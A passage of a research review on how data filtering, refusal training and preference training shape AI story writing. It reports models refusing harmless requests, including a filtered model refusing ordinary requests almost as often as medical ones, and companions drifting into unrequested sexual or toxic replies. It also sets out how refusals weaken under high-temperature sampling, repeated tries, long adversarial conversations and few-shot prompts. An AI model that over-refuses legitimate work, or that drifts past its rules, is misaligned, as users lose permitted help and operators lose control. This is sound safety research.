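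Li and colleagues then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. They prompted the models to write respectful text. They also tried steering, which finds a direction in a model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, and pushes the activity away from the toxic side while the model writes. Finally, they tried the two usual forms of post-training, one on example answers and the other on preference judgements. They had the models continue prompts from two collections, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), and used Perspective to score the results from 0 to 100. They also measured each model's loss on ordinary web text. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic text.

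| Method | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% | RTP, clean | RTP, 10% | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
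| Example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference judgements | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Before any correction, the model trained on 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After each correction it was the less toxic of the two, although training on example answers made only a small difference.

Strong steering of the model trained with toxic data produced the lowest toxicity, but it also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary English, so its stories would presumably suffer as well. The number of equally likely tokens the model was in effect choosing between, calculated by raising e to the power of the loss, rose from about 14 to 25. Weak steering left this number at about 14, and the model was still less toxic on both sets of prompts than the clean model under medium steering, which had a higher loss. This comparison is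 the best evidence that toxic data helps, because toxicity fell without harming the model's general ability.

Li and colleagues explain the result by what they call entanglement. A model represents many more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. If vᵢ is the direction of concept i, as an arrow of length one, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

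Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

An overlap of zero means the concept has its own direction, and an overlap of one means it shares its direction with another concept. If insults and grief overlap by 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from insults also pushes it 0.8 units away from grief, so it might write a widow at a funeral as oddly cheerful. According to the theory, a concept that is rare in the training data overlaps with more common ones, and more examples help to separate it.

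To test this, Li and colleagues built a tiny model with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn. When they made some patterns rare, those patterns became more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as they added more examples of them. They also trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the internal activity of real models. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model trained with 25% toxic data than for the one trained on clean data. The first model therefore represented toxicity somewhat more clearly, but this doesn't show that toxicity overlapped less with grief or other concepts, so the explanation is plausible but not established for real models.

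Toxicity after steering was lowest when 10% of the training data was toxic and rose at higher shares. Li and colleagues recommend that developers find the right share by experiment. They studied only toxicity, but they suggest that leaving out other kinds of unwanted text could have unintended effects on role-play.

Steering has a practical advantage for fiction because an operator can change its strength without retraining the model. The operator could set it high for a children's story and turn it off for a war novel in which a bigoted guard has to sound bigoted. Within a single story, however, the same setting would affect both the guard and a kindly innkeeper.

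### Labelling toxic text

Prabhumoye and colleagues tested their proposal to label toxic passages instead of deleting them. They put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" in front of 90% of the passages that scored at least 0.5 on Perspective, and a non-toxic label in front of 90% of those that scored below 0.1. They left passages with scores in between unchanged. When the trained model is used to write, the operator puts the non-toxic label in front of the prompt.

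The comparison models trained on data in which harmless passages replaced the toxic ones. Every model received about 100,000 prompts and wrote 25 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long. The toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of the 25 is toxic. Averaged over four set-ups with models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, filtering cut this probability by 17% and labelling cut it by 61%, to 0.14. With a model of 8.3 billion parameters, the cuts were about 20% and 70%.

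Labelling depends on giving the model the right label when it generates text. Without that label, the improvement was 54 percentage points smaller, which removed nearly all of the benefit. Prabhumoye and colleagues point out that the toxic label would have the opposite effect, making the output more toxic. An operator who controls the prompt could therefore let villains speak freely in one product but not in another. If the developer publishes the weights, every user can choose the label.

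Li and colleagues tried the same kind of labelling on their own models. It cut the toxicity score on ToxiGen prompts from 41.4 to 19.0, but the score on RealToxicityPrompts only fell from 31.2 to 30.1. Prabhumoye and colleagues had measured their 61% reduction on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The two teams trained different models and calculated toxicity differently, so neither result refutes the other, but developers shouldn't count on a 61% reduction.

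The experiments on labelling also complicate what Longpre and colleagues found about recognising toxicity. When Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced toxic passages with harmless ones, their models became 2.5% better at detecting insults and other offensive text. When they instead deleted whole toxic documents, a model became 8% worse. Chance may explain part of that drop, because the deletion removed only 2.5% of the documents, which seems too little to do so much damage, and they compared only one pair of small models. Still, the contrast makes it doubtful that every toxicity filter makes models worse at recognising toxicity.

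In a novel, a toxicity label would cover much more than the offensive words. Each labelled passage was about 2,000 tokens long, so if a guard's insults made a passage count as toxic, the label would also cover the description of the courtyard and the innkeeper's jokes. A model asked for non-toxic text might then avoid scenes with men like the guard, as well as the insults themselves. Continuations of 20 tokens are too short to show whether it does.

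### When to introduce safety data

Developers can also rewrite harmful documents instead of deleting or labelling them, and choose when to introduce the rewritten text during training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The safety data consisted of harmful documents rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In one version, a special tag also marked unsafe text. One model was trained on this data from the start, two were trained on only safe text until the data was added after 20% or 60% of training, and a fourth was trained on only safe text throughout.

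With ordinary sampling, the fourth model was the least safe base model because it completed harmful requests most often. The models that got the safety data after 20% or 60% of the training were the safest. The order changed with SafeBeam, another way of choosing the text, which develops ten continuations side by side and repeatedly discards the half that seem most likely to lead to the unsafe tag. With SafeBeam, introducing the safety data from the beginning worked best. In a story, SafeBeam, like the method of Lipkin and colleagues, would tend to drop dangerous plots early.

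Including safety data from the start of training did little harm to general ability. The model trained this way averaged 37.2% on seven tests, compared with 36.1% for the model trained only on safe text. Its training data included rewritten versions of harmful documents, and it answered about twice as many trivia questions correctly (12.7% compared with 6.0%). It also complied slightly more often with harmless requests, except under SafeBeam, where early safety data led to a few more refusals.

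Sam and colleagues acknowledge that a model that gets the data earlier also gets more of it. But the safest models under ordinary sampling were those that got it neither earliest nor latest, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. The safe-only model's poor result is harder to interpret because that model missed both the descriptions of harmful acts and the example refusals, and either omission could explain why it complied so readily.

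### Why facts and manner may respond differently

Filtering left models with a lasting ignorance of biology and medicine, but its effects on toxicity were smaller and sometimes the opposite of what was intended. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a fact is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a filter can find most of them. Toxicity is a tendency that requires no special knowledge, since a model can build an insult out of ordinary words.

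Whether a filter removes something completely depends heavily on how many documents contain it. Suppose a filter misses 5% of the relevant documents, and its misses are independent. A fact that appears in ten documents has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of disappearing completely. If something appears in a million documents, about 50,000 of them get through. Contempt and cruelty are surely closer to the second case.

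If the explanation is right, a manner of writing should be much easier to bring back than a fact. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxicity and other harmful content. These models didn't consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones, and a prompt with a few examples was enough to get harmful answers from them. To bring back a manner of writing, a prompt apparently only has to show the model what kind of text to write, whereas it has to supply any fact the model is missing.

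Rathi and Radford also trained their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with token removal refused these about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The experiments on toxicity suggested the opposite, because models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford think that a model that lacks certain facts only has to detect unfamiliar material in a question. Toxic text consists of familiar words, so the model has to understand how someone is using them. This fits their finding that the filtered models could tell medical from other text almost as well as the unfiltered one, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, both of which were unfamiliar.

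However, the distinction between facts and manner doesn't explain one of their results. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Its developers had removed facts rather than a manner, but it still became harder to control, so how a filter removes text matters too.

The studies also differ in too many other ways to compare cleanly. Those that filtered out facts mostly tested models with exam questions, while those that filtered by manner of writing used Perspective scores, and the models differed in size and training data. A better experiment would start with one dataset, remove medical text for one model and the same number of tokens of abusive text for another, and then measure how much retraining each model needs to regain what it lost.

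Operators of story-writing models most often want to limit sex and gore, but none of these experiments removed them as a separate category. An explicit love scene requires few rare facts, and its ingredients appear throughout ordinary novels, so it would probably behave more like a manner of writing, while the recipe for the duke's poison would behave more like a fact. Filtering might make explicit love scenes rarer and clumsier, but a user could bring them back by starting the story with a few pages of their own.

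### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied this kind of filtering to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot places it in the class of models with three trillion parameters, over 400 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues' models have (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The company planned to publish the weights and wanted to avoid helping hackers, so it cut hacking data before the release (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

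InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) explains that Moonshot removed data on hacking from the training text and from the practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error. On a test of finding and exploiting flaws in software, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. Moonshot says the new model is still better at hacking than its predecessor and kept its general programming skills.

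The measures doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it still succeeded on about four out of five tasks. Rathi and Radford's filtered models, by contrast, fell almost to chance on medical exams. The difference is probably because hacking relies heavily on programming, which Moonshot deliberately kept. A model that understands how software works can figure out many ways to break it, but it can't work out the symptoms of a disease from articles about farming.

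Hacking thus differs from both rare facts and style, and the effect of filtering seems to depend mainly on how much of a skill the remaining text still teaches. The small drop could also have other causes. Moonshot's filter may have been lenient, or a model this large may have learned a lot from the few documents that got through. Rathi and Radford worry that the second could happen with future models, although in their own experiments filtering became more effective as models grew.

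An operator who wants a model to write romance but not erotica is in a similar position to Moonshot. The model would still learn about desire, bodies and the conventions of a love scene from the romances, so deleting the explicit stories might reduce its ability to write erotica by no more than Moonshot's filter reduced hacking.

### What the tests leave out about stories

None of these experiments measured the quality of stories, either with human readers or with a model as the judge. The closest is LAMBADA, one of O'Brien and colleagues' general tests, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage from a novel. In HellaSwag, another of their tests, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. Prabhumoye and colleagues did test writing, but the task was to turn a few facts about a restaurant into a short description. Rathi and Radford had their models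 answer health questions and follow everyday instructions.

These tests can miss a good deal of damage to fiction, partly because they average over many subjects. Suppose 2% of the 5,000 novel passages in a test describe violence. If filtering lowers a model's accuracy on those passages from 70% to 50%, its overall score falls by only 0.4 points, and chance alone can easily produce a difference that small in a test this size. The researchers would report no loss of ability, even though the model had become much worse at the violent passages that matter to crime writers.

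Standard tests also measure only whether a model gives the expected answer. A filtered model might correctly predict the last word of a murder scene but still give every murderer the same motive, or fail to keep a cruel character consistent after three chapters. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways these tests don't detect.

An easy improvement would be to measure loss separately for love scenes, murders and quarrels from novels outside the models' training data, as Rathi and Radford did for medicine, the neighbouring field of biology and everything else. To test quality directly, researchers could use the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues have published. Both are base models, so they can continue a story given only its opening, and readers could compare the results without knowing which model wrote which.

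## Whether trained refusals hold through long and varied stories

A model can probably still write a good deal of sex and gore after its training data is filtered, so developers rely on refusal training to prevent this. Most tests of that training check a model's reply to a single request. But story writers often want surprising prose and may continue the same story for weeks.

### How refusal training works

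Refusal training starts with example replies, including refusals where the rules call for them, which the model learns to predict token by token. Judges then compare pairs of replies, and developers use the comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, which gives each reply a score r. In the standard version, the scores have to fit the judges' choices by this formula:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

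Finally, the language model writes replies of its own, and the developers adjust its weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version. If this training worked perfectly, the result would be

new probability of a reply = old probability × e^(r/β), rescaled so that all replies add up to one

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a user asks for the exact recipe of the apprentice's poison, and the model is at first equally likely to refuse or to write the scene. If the refusal scores 2 points higher and β is 0.5, the refusal becomes e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the scene, which is 98% against 2%.

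Refusal training makes a model unlikely to write a scene with dangerous details about poisons, but the model still has what it learned about them. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Assistant Axis* that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the helpful assistant its developers want. Later retraining or deliberate effort by a user can undo refusals.

Training can reward responses other than a flat refusal. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe text according to its severity and credits helpfulness. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Tests that only count refusals are a poor measure of how well a toned-down scene follows the rules.

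### The first words of a reply

Refusal training mostly affects the start of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) showed this with Llama-2 and Gemma models, whose trained versions differed from the base models mainly in the first few tokens. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described current models this way.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains why refusal training mostly changes the opening of a reply. Once a reply begins "I'm sorry, but I", even a base model would probably continue with "can't", so the rest of the refusal teaches the model little new.

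A reply that opens as a story has therefore already passed the point where the training is strongest. If a quarrel turns into a forbidden scene in the sixth paragraph, the model has already written several hundred tokens of prose, and the most likely continuation is more prose.

Developers can extend the effect further into a reply by changing the order of the training examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested this by measuring how much less likely each token of an unsafe reply became. Between the 20th and the 100th token, the new order raised the average reduction from 3.3 to 9.0 on a logarithmic scale. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token in that range became about 8,100 times less likely instead of 27 times.

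Models can also still recognise harmful text as they write it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a signal in models' internal activity that separates harmful from harmless replies and grows clearer as the reply gets longer. An operator could use such a signal to stop a reply partway through, but a signal that works on harmful answers might also react to a villain's monologue in a harmless story.

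### Refusals at high temperature

Writers who want more varied prose can raise the temperature, but this also makes refusals less certain. In the poison example, suppose the first token decides between the refusal, at 98.2%, and the scene, at 1.8%. At a temperature of 2, the odds of refusal fall from about 55 to 1 to their square root, about 7.4 to 1, and the scene's chance rises to 12%.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on real models in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. They gave seven open-weight models, with up to 27 billion parameters, 2,650 prompts from three public collections. About half were requests that a model should refuse. They first recorded which prompts each model refused at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token. Then they ran every prompt ten times at each of three higher temperatures, and three classifiers voted on whether each reply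 was a refusal.

At T = 1, the models still refused 94.0–99.7% of the time, depending on the model and the collection. At T = 2, they refused 84.0–97.9% of the time, with an average of 91.9%. Some of the replies that were no longer refusals were gibberish, which Howard and colleagues counted as failures. The table excludes gibberish and shows how many of the refused prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries.

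| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | T = 2 with refusal gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

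A writer who asks for several versions of a scene can easily make ten tries without meaning to get around anything.

Raising the temperature changed how the models worded refusals more than how often they refused. When Qwen2.5 was given harmful requests that it had refused at temperature zero, replies with a standard refusal opening fell from 72.5% at T = 1 to 47.3% at T = 2, while coherent replies that weren't refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. These failures were concentrated on certain prompts. If every prompt had a 6.2% chance of failing on each try, about 47% would fail at least once in ten tries, but only 25.1% did.

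The last column of the table shows the remedy that Howard and colleagues propose, which relies on the predictable openings of refusals. For example, 87 of Qwen2.5's 91 refusals of harmful requests in one collection began "I'm sorry, but I". The method works as follows:

1. The model starts its reply at temperature zero.
2. After each token, the software compares the text with a list of known refusal openings.
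3. If the text stops matching, the software throws it away and the model starts again from the prompt at the high temperature.
4. If the text keeps matching, the user gets the temperature-zero refusal.

On average, this raised the share of refusals that held at T = 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%, and it added 2–4% to the typical waiting time for requests the models answered. It left at least 98.1% of those requests on ordinary high-temperature sampling, so their replies were as varied as before. One competing method, which screens prompts in advance, switched up to 77% of such requests in one collection to temperature zero, where a writer who asked for ten versions of a scene would get the same one each time.

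The gate preserves mistaken refusals as well as correct ones, which is a drawback for writers. A model that wrongly refuses a harmless request at temperature zero may answer on the second or third try without the gate, but with it the model repeats the refusal nearly every time. At temperature 2, Gemma-4-E4B answered 76.6% of the harmless requests in one collection without the gate and 68.5% with it.

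None of this was tested on stories. Howard and colleagues used single prompts and cut every reply off at 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, so they couldn't see whether a model that began a permitted scene later wrote something forbidden. Their classifiers also had some trouble with fiction. When three of the researchers checked 50 replies by hand, they disagreed with the classifiers on five. The classifiers had labeled two of these, about Sherlock Holmes's medical records and the GPS coordinates of Wonderland, as refusals, but most of the researchers had not.

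### A hundred turns later

Two studies followed models through about a hundred turns of conversation and got opposite results.

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a classifier judged whether each reply was safe. At first 85–100% of the replies were safe, but this fell to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the fifty-first.

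Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) found in *Persistent Personas?* that models playing a character refused more unsafe questions as the conversation went on. They had seven models play characters such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000 for more than a hundred rounds, and inserted safety questions at ten points. At the start, the models answered more unsafe questions in character than they did without a character, but they gradually moved back towards their default behaviour. When the conversation was about the character, the models also came to refuse more harmless questions, especially those about public or fictional people.

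The difference most likely comes from what the earlier turns contained. Salmani and Lewis's simulated user pursued the same goal throughout, while the vampire's interviewer had talked about favourite books before asking the unsafe question. Length alone evidently doesn't have to weaken refusals, and Salmani and Lewis don't claim that it does. A long story falls between these two cases, because its earlier chapters prepare for later scenes even if the writer never argues with a refusal.

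How long a rule holds may also depend on where it comes from. Operators often put their rules in a system prompt, standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research in which models drifted from such instructions within eight rounds, possibly because the growing conversation outweighed them. An operator's ban on gore might fade in this way. Rules learned in training may last longer, because they are part of the default behaviour that Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw models return to.

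The kind of conversation matters too. Lu and colleagues found a direction in three models' internal activity that tracks how closely each is acting as its usual assistant. Coding and practical questions kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional confessions from users and questions about the model's nature moved them away from it. This drift predicted harmful or bizarre replies. Ghosts, bards and tricksters are at the far end, so a model that narrates a ghost story well has probably moved some way from the assistant, and a user who confides in the ghost might move the model further.

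### Two weeks with role-play companions

Simulated users are poor evidence of what ordinary people do. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied real users of role-play companions, which are chatbots that play a lasting character. They interviewed 16 adults, then recruited 102 for a 14-day study on a site they had built. The site offered versions of 500 popular characters from the companion service Character.AI, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

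The participants chatted every day for a week and then stopped for a week. They reported their mood three times a day during the first week and filled in a depression questionnaire at the start, middle and end. OpenAI's moderation classifier screened all 17,305 exchanges, and two of the researchers checked what it flagged.

About 17% of the exchanges were flagged. Of all exchanges, 9.6% were flagged for violence and 6.7% for harassment, while 23 exchanges were flagged for sexual content. Participants with few signs of depression, loneliness or anxiety had the highest share of flagged exchanges, 24%, compared with 6–12% in the three more vulnerable groups. Mood generally rose during each day's chats. In one vulnerable group, depression scores fell during the week of use and rose again afterwards, but that group had ten people and the study had no comparison group that didn't chat.

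Deng and colleagues recorded where the first and last risk flags appeared in each day's chat. On average, the first came 13–46% of the way through and the last 51–93%, depending on the group and the day. The researchers interpret this as risk that emerges after the user and the character have built a relationship.

Chance could produce much the same pattern. If n flags fall at random points in a chat, the first comes on average 1/(n + 1) of the way through and the last n/(n + 1). The participants averaged about four flagged exchanges a day, which would put the first at 20% and the last at 80%. The trend over the week doesn't suggest escalation either. Violence fell from 11.6% of exchanges on the first day to 8.8% on the seventh, and harassment fell from 8.0% to 3.8%.

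The interviews are better evidence of drift. One person said that companions sometimes became "too sexual or suggestive when I was not looking for that". Another had vented to a harsh character, whose increasingly toxic replies made the person angrier. These are recollections from a few volunteers, but they describe stories developing in ways the user hadn't asked for.

### Broken rules and disliked rules

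A flag in Deng and colleagues' data doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 broke a rule. In one example, a participant describes cutting up an opponent, and the manga villain Sukuna cheers them on. In another, a participant asks Walter White, the drug maker in *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison, and he chooses death. A third, flagged as harassment, is a chat with a Spider-Man character about "fat cats". By contrast, the characters consistently turned down explicit sexual requests, usually with a joke and in character.

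Deng and colleagues worry that the system can't tell role-play from a real decision about suicide, which is a serious concern if the user is depressed. But Walter White's answer suits the character, and a rule that allows dark fiction would presumably allow it. Better refusal training wouldn't satisfy critics of the answer, because they want a different rule. The same is true of critics of Muse's explicit chats, which Meta says it intended.

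Testers can separate the two questions by scoring a model against its operator's own rules. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) does this for role-play. One of its roles is a lich-king, an undead sorcerer who must treat everything in the story as real. The role has a safeword, "lantern", and the model must also tone the scene down if the player asks for a pause, seems distressed or claims to be under 18. The model is therefore correct to make a horrible threat as the lich-king, but it clearly breaks the rules if it makes the same threat after the player has typed "lantern", or if it mocks the player for using the safeword.

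Many widely used tests don't distinguish between a model breaking its rules and a model writing dark content that its rules allow. Howard and colleagues measured whether a model keeps to its own refusals, right or wrong, and Salmani and Lewis used a classifier to judge safety. Both methods are reasonable for requests about weapons. In a horror story, though, a falling "safe" rate could mean that the model is breaking its rules, or only that the story has reached the frightening part.

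### Checking the whole session

Suppose an operator allows fights but not torture. The model passes a test by refusing a direct request for a torture scene. In a real story, though, a duke's guards might question an apprentice, then shout at her, then keep her awake, with each scene a little harsher than the last. The writer never asks for torture and may only type "continue". A test of single requests can't detect this drift, because none of the requests contains anything to refuse.

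In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that developers should assess whole interactions instead of single turns. They call for oversight that tracks earlier turns, clear criteria for when to step in, and responses such as human review or stopping updates to the system's memory. Salmani and Lewis similarly suggest that systems should add up risk across turns.

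Adding up the risk scores of passages would work badly for novels. If a harmless passage in a war story scores 0.02 on average, 500 of them add up to 10, and the filter would eventually stop every long war story, however mild. Keeping a record of the facts the rules depend on would make more sense, such as the characters' ages, who has consented to what, and whether anyone in the story is a real person. The checker could then compare each new passage with both the record and the rules.

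Keeping the record is the difficult part. A checker that reread the whole story after every passage would read about 125,000 passages by the end of a 500-passage book (1 + 2 + … + 500), unless it could reuse its earlier work. Using a summary would take less computation, but the summary might leave out a detail that matters later. Many writers return to a story in new conversations, so the record has to last between sessions. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that systems can later treat stored material as established fact. If the record wrongly lists an adult character as 16, the checker could block her love scenes for the rest of the book. The checker would also have to store private fiction, which AI Dungeon's players had good reason to dislike.

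Nobody in these studies wrote a book. The longest conversation in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiments reached about 110,000 tokens, the length of a novel, but consisted of separate questions and tasks. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tests companions over many turns, but it instructs its simulated user to keep pressing when the character deflects. Deng and colleagues studied real participants, but asked them to chat for only about ten minutes a day. It is still unknown how often a model breaks its rules in a 400-page story when the writer isn't trying to make it do so.

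## What safety and preference training cost the writing

Refusal training is only one part of post-training, which also teaches a model to follow instructions and write replies that people like. If the model's stories become dull, the cause may have nothing to do with forbidden content. Operators need to know which part of the training made the stories dull, because loosening the rules on sex and violence won't help if the cause was that judges preferred pleasant prose.

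### Poems before and after post-training

The simplest test compares a base model with assistants built from it. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, ran this test on the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-3.1. They compared each base model with Meta's own assistant and with three models trained using Tulu 3, an openly published recipe, one from the end of each stage. Tulu 3 trains a model first on example answers, then on preference judgements, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error.

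West and Potts asked the larger models for four-line poems on everyday subjects. Readers recruited online compared poems by the base model, Meta's assistant and the finished Tulu model. For each of four subjects (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones), the readers judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate contests. Each contest had five poems from each model, shown in random pairs. West and Potts used the 60 comparisons in each contest to rank the poems, and recorded which model had written the top one.

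| Contests won | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's assistant | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu, all stages | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model's coffee poem is about adenosine, receptors and synapses. The Tulu model's is about a rich aroma and "a soothing friend".

If the three models were equally original, the chance of one of them winning all four contests would be only about 4% (3 × (1/3)⁴), so the base model's lead in originality is probably real. The base model won none of the four contests for pleasantness, but this is weaker evidence, because any given model would lose all four by chance 20% of the time. Readers also disagreed about the base model's poems, which had the worst median rank for preference (10.5 out of 15) even though one of them won a contest.

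Readers tended to prefer the poems they ranked as pleasant (an average rank correlation of 0.34, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Originality had almost no relation to preference (−0.08). Developers who train a model on preferences like these are therefore likely to get pleasant poems, even if they didn't intend to.

None of the four subjects is related to sex, violence or poison. A rule against such content seems unlikely to make a poem about the weather less original, although safety examples might affect a model's style more generally.

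### How preferences reduce variety

Preference training can reduce variety even without a rule against any content. As in refusal training, the ideal result multiplies each reply's probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's score and β is the strength of the penalty for change. Suppose a base model has ten equally likely endings for the story of the apothecary's apprentice, and judges score the one in which she makes peace with the duke's family one point higher than the rest. If β is 0.5, that ending becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as each of the others, and its share rises from 10% to 45%. If β is 0.25, its share rises to 86%, and readers will rarely see the other nine endings, even though the judges didn't object to them. This is a more ordinary cause of mode collapse than the one in the mathematical proofs, where a program writes less varied text to avoid mistakes.

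The loss of variety in real models is large. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B answer open-ended requests from real chats ten times each, then grouped the answers that meant the same thing. The ten answers fell into an average of 8.13 groups for the base model and 2.58 for the post-trained one. However, a scoring model rated the quality of the base model's answers at 1.28 and the post-trained model's at 7.62. Scoring models of this kind, like post-trained models, usually learn from people's preferences, so the score may favour the post-trained style, but that bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

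West and Potts tested variety more directly by asking for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The post-trained models chose 7 far too often, and Meta's assistant chose it most of the time. When asked for ten numbers at once, the post-trained models most often gave ten different ones, which a random series would do only about once in 650 tries. If the same habit applies to names, a writer who asks for ten heroines in one reply will get ten different names, but ten writers who each ask for one heroine may all get the same name.

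Two games measure how predictable the models became at each stage. In hide and seek, the model chooses one of seven hiding places, and an opponent who knows the model's probabilities searches the most likely one. Rock paper scissors works similarly. The table shows win percentage minus loss percentage for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Player | Hide and seek | Rock paper scissors |
|---|---|---|
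| Completely random player | 71.4 | 0 |
| Base model | 51.0 | −15.0 |
| Tulu, example answers only | 6.2 | −21.3 |
| Tulu, with preference judgements | −30.2 | −34.0 |
| Tulu, all stages | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's assistant | −38.0 | −50.1 |

Training on example answers did slightly more damage than the later preference judgements in hide and seek, but less in rock paper scissors. Both stages evidently make a model more predictable. West and Potts had no version that differed only in its safety data, and they left the version trained only on example answers out of the poetry contests.

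A story can also be predictable because of the model's pretraining data. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for love stories about a nurse. Unless the opening said otherwise, the nurse was usually a woman in love with a man. In some stories that began with a nurse "and his partner", the nurse still turned out to be a woman. Rios-Sialer thinks that models mainly amplify the dominant patterns in their training text, and that post-training then reduces variety further. The experiment tested only a finished model, so it can't show how much each stage contributed.

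### Playing villains

If safety training harms fiction, the harm should be easiest to find in villains. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), from Tencent and Sun Yat-sen University, looked for it there in *Too Good to be Bad*. They chose 800 characters from a collection of scenes based on novels, 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon from *Game of Thrones*. They gave each language model a description of the character and the scene, and told it to play the part as an expert actor.

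A judging model then listed every lapse from the character's traits and rated each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the ratings, Dₘ is the worst single rating and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term makes up for the extra chances to go wrong in a long scene.

In one test scene, the scheming fairy queen Maeve tries to get into a rival's tower. The judge found two lapses in the version by Claude Opus 4.1. Maeve gives away valuable information too cheaply (5 points), and she snarls with rage when she should stay in control (3 points). Suppose she speaks six times. Her score is then

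5 − 0.5 × 8 − 0.1 × 5 + 0.15 × 6 = 1.4

The Chinese model GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits, and the judge found only one lapse by Maeve, a reckless provocation (4 points). That version has six turns and scores 3.5. The bonus for length is rather generous, because a minor lapse lowers the score by at most 0.6 points and four more faultless turns would make up for it.

The average score across all models was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The total drop of 0.59 is about the deduction for one more minor lapse per character. Most of it (0.43) came between flawed characters and egoists, and villains scored only 0.09 lower than egoists. Whether the prompt used the first or third person hardly mattered, and letting the models reason before they answered didn't help with villains.

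Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which they think suppresses selfish and deceitful behaviour even when it is plainly fictional. Their results fit this explanation, since hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness lowered villains' scores the most. Some of the easiest villains to portray were simple, violent brutes, such as Francis Begbie in *Trainspotting*. A model that had only learned to avoid violence should have portrayed him poorly. Training a model to be honest and helpful seems a likelier cause of these failures than training it to refuse gore.

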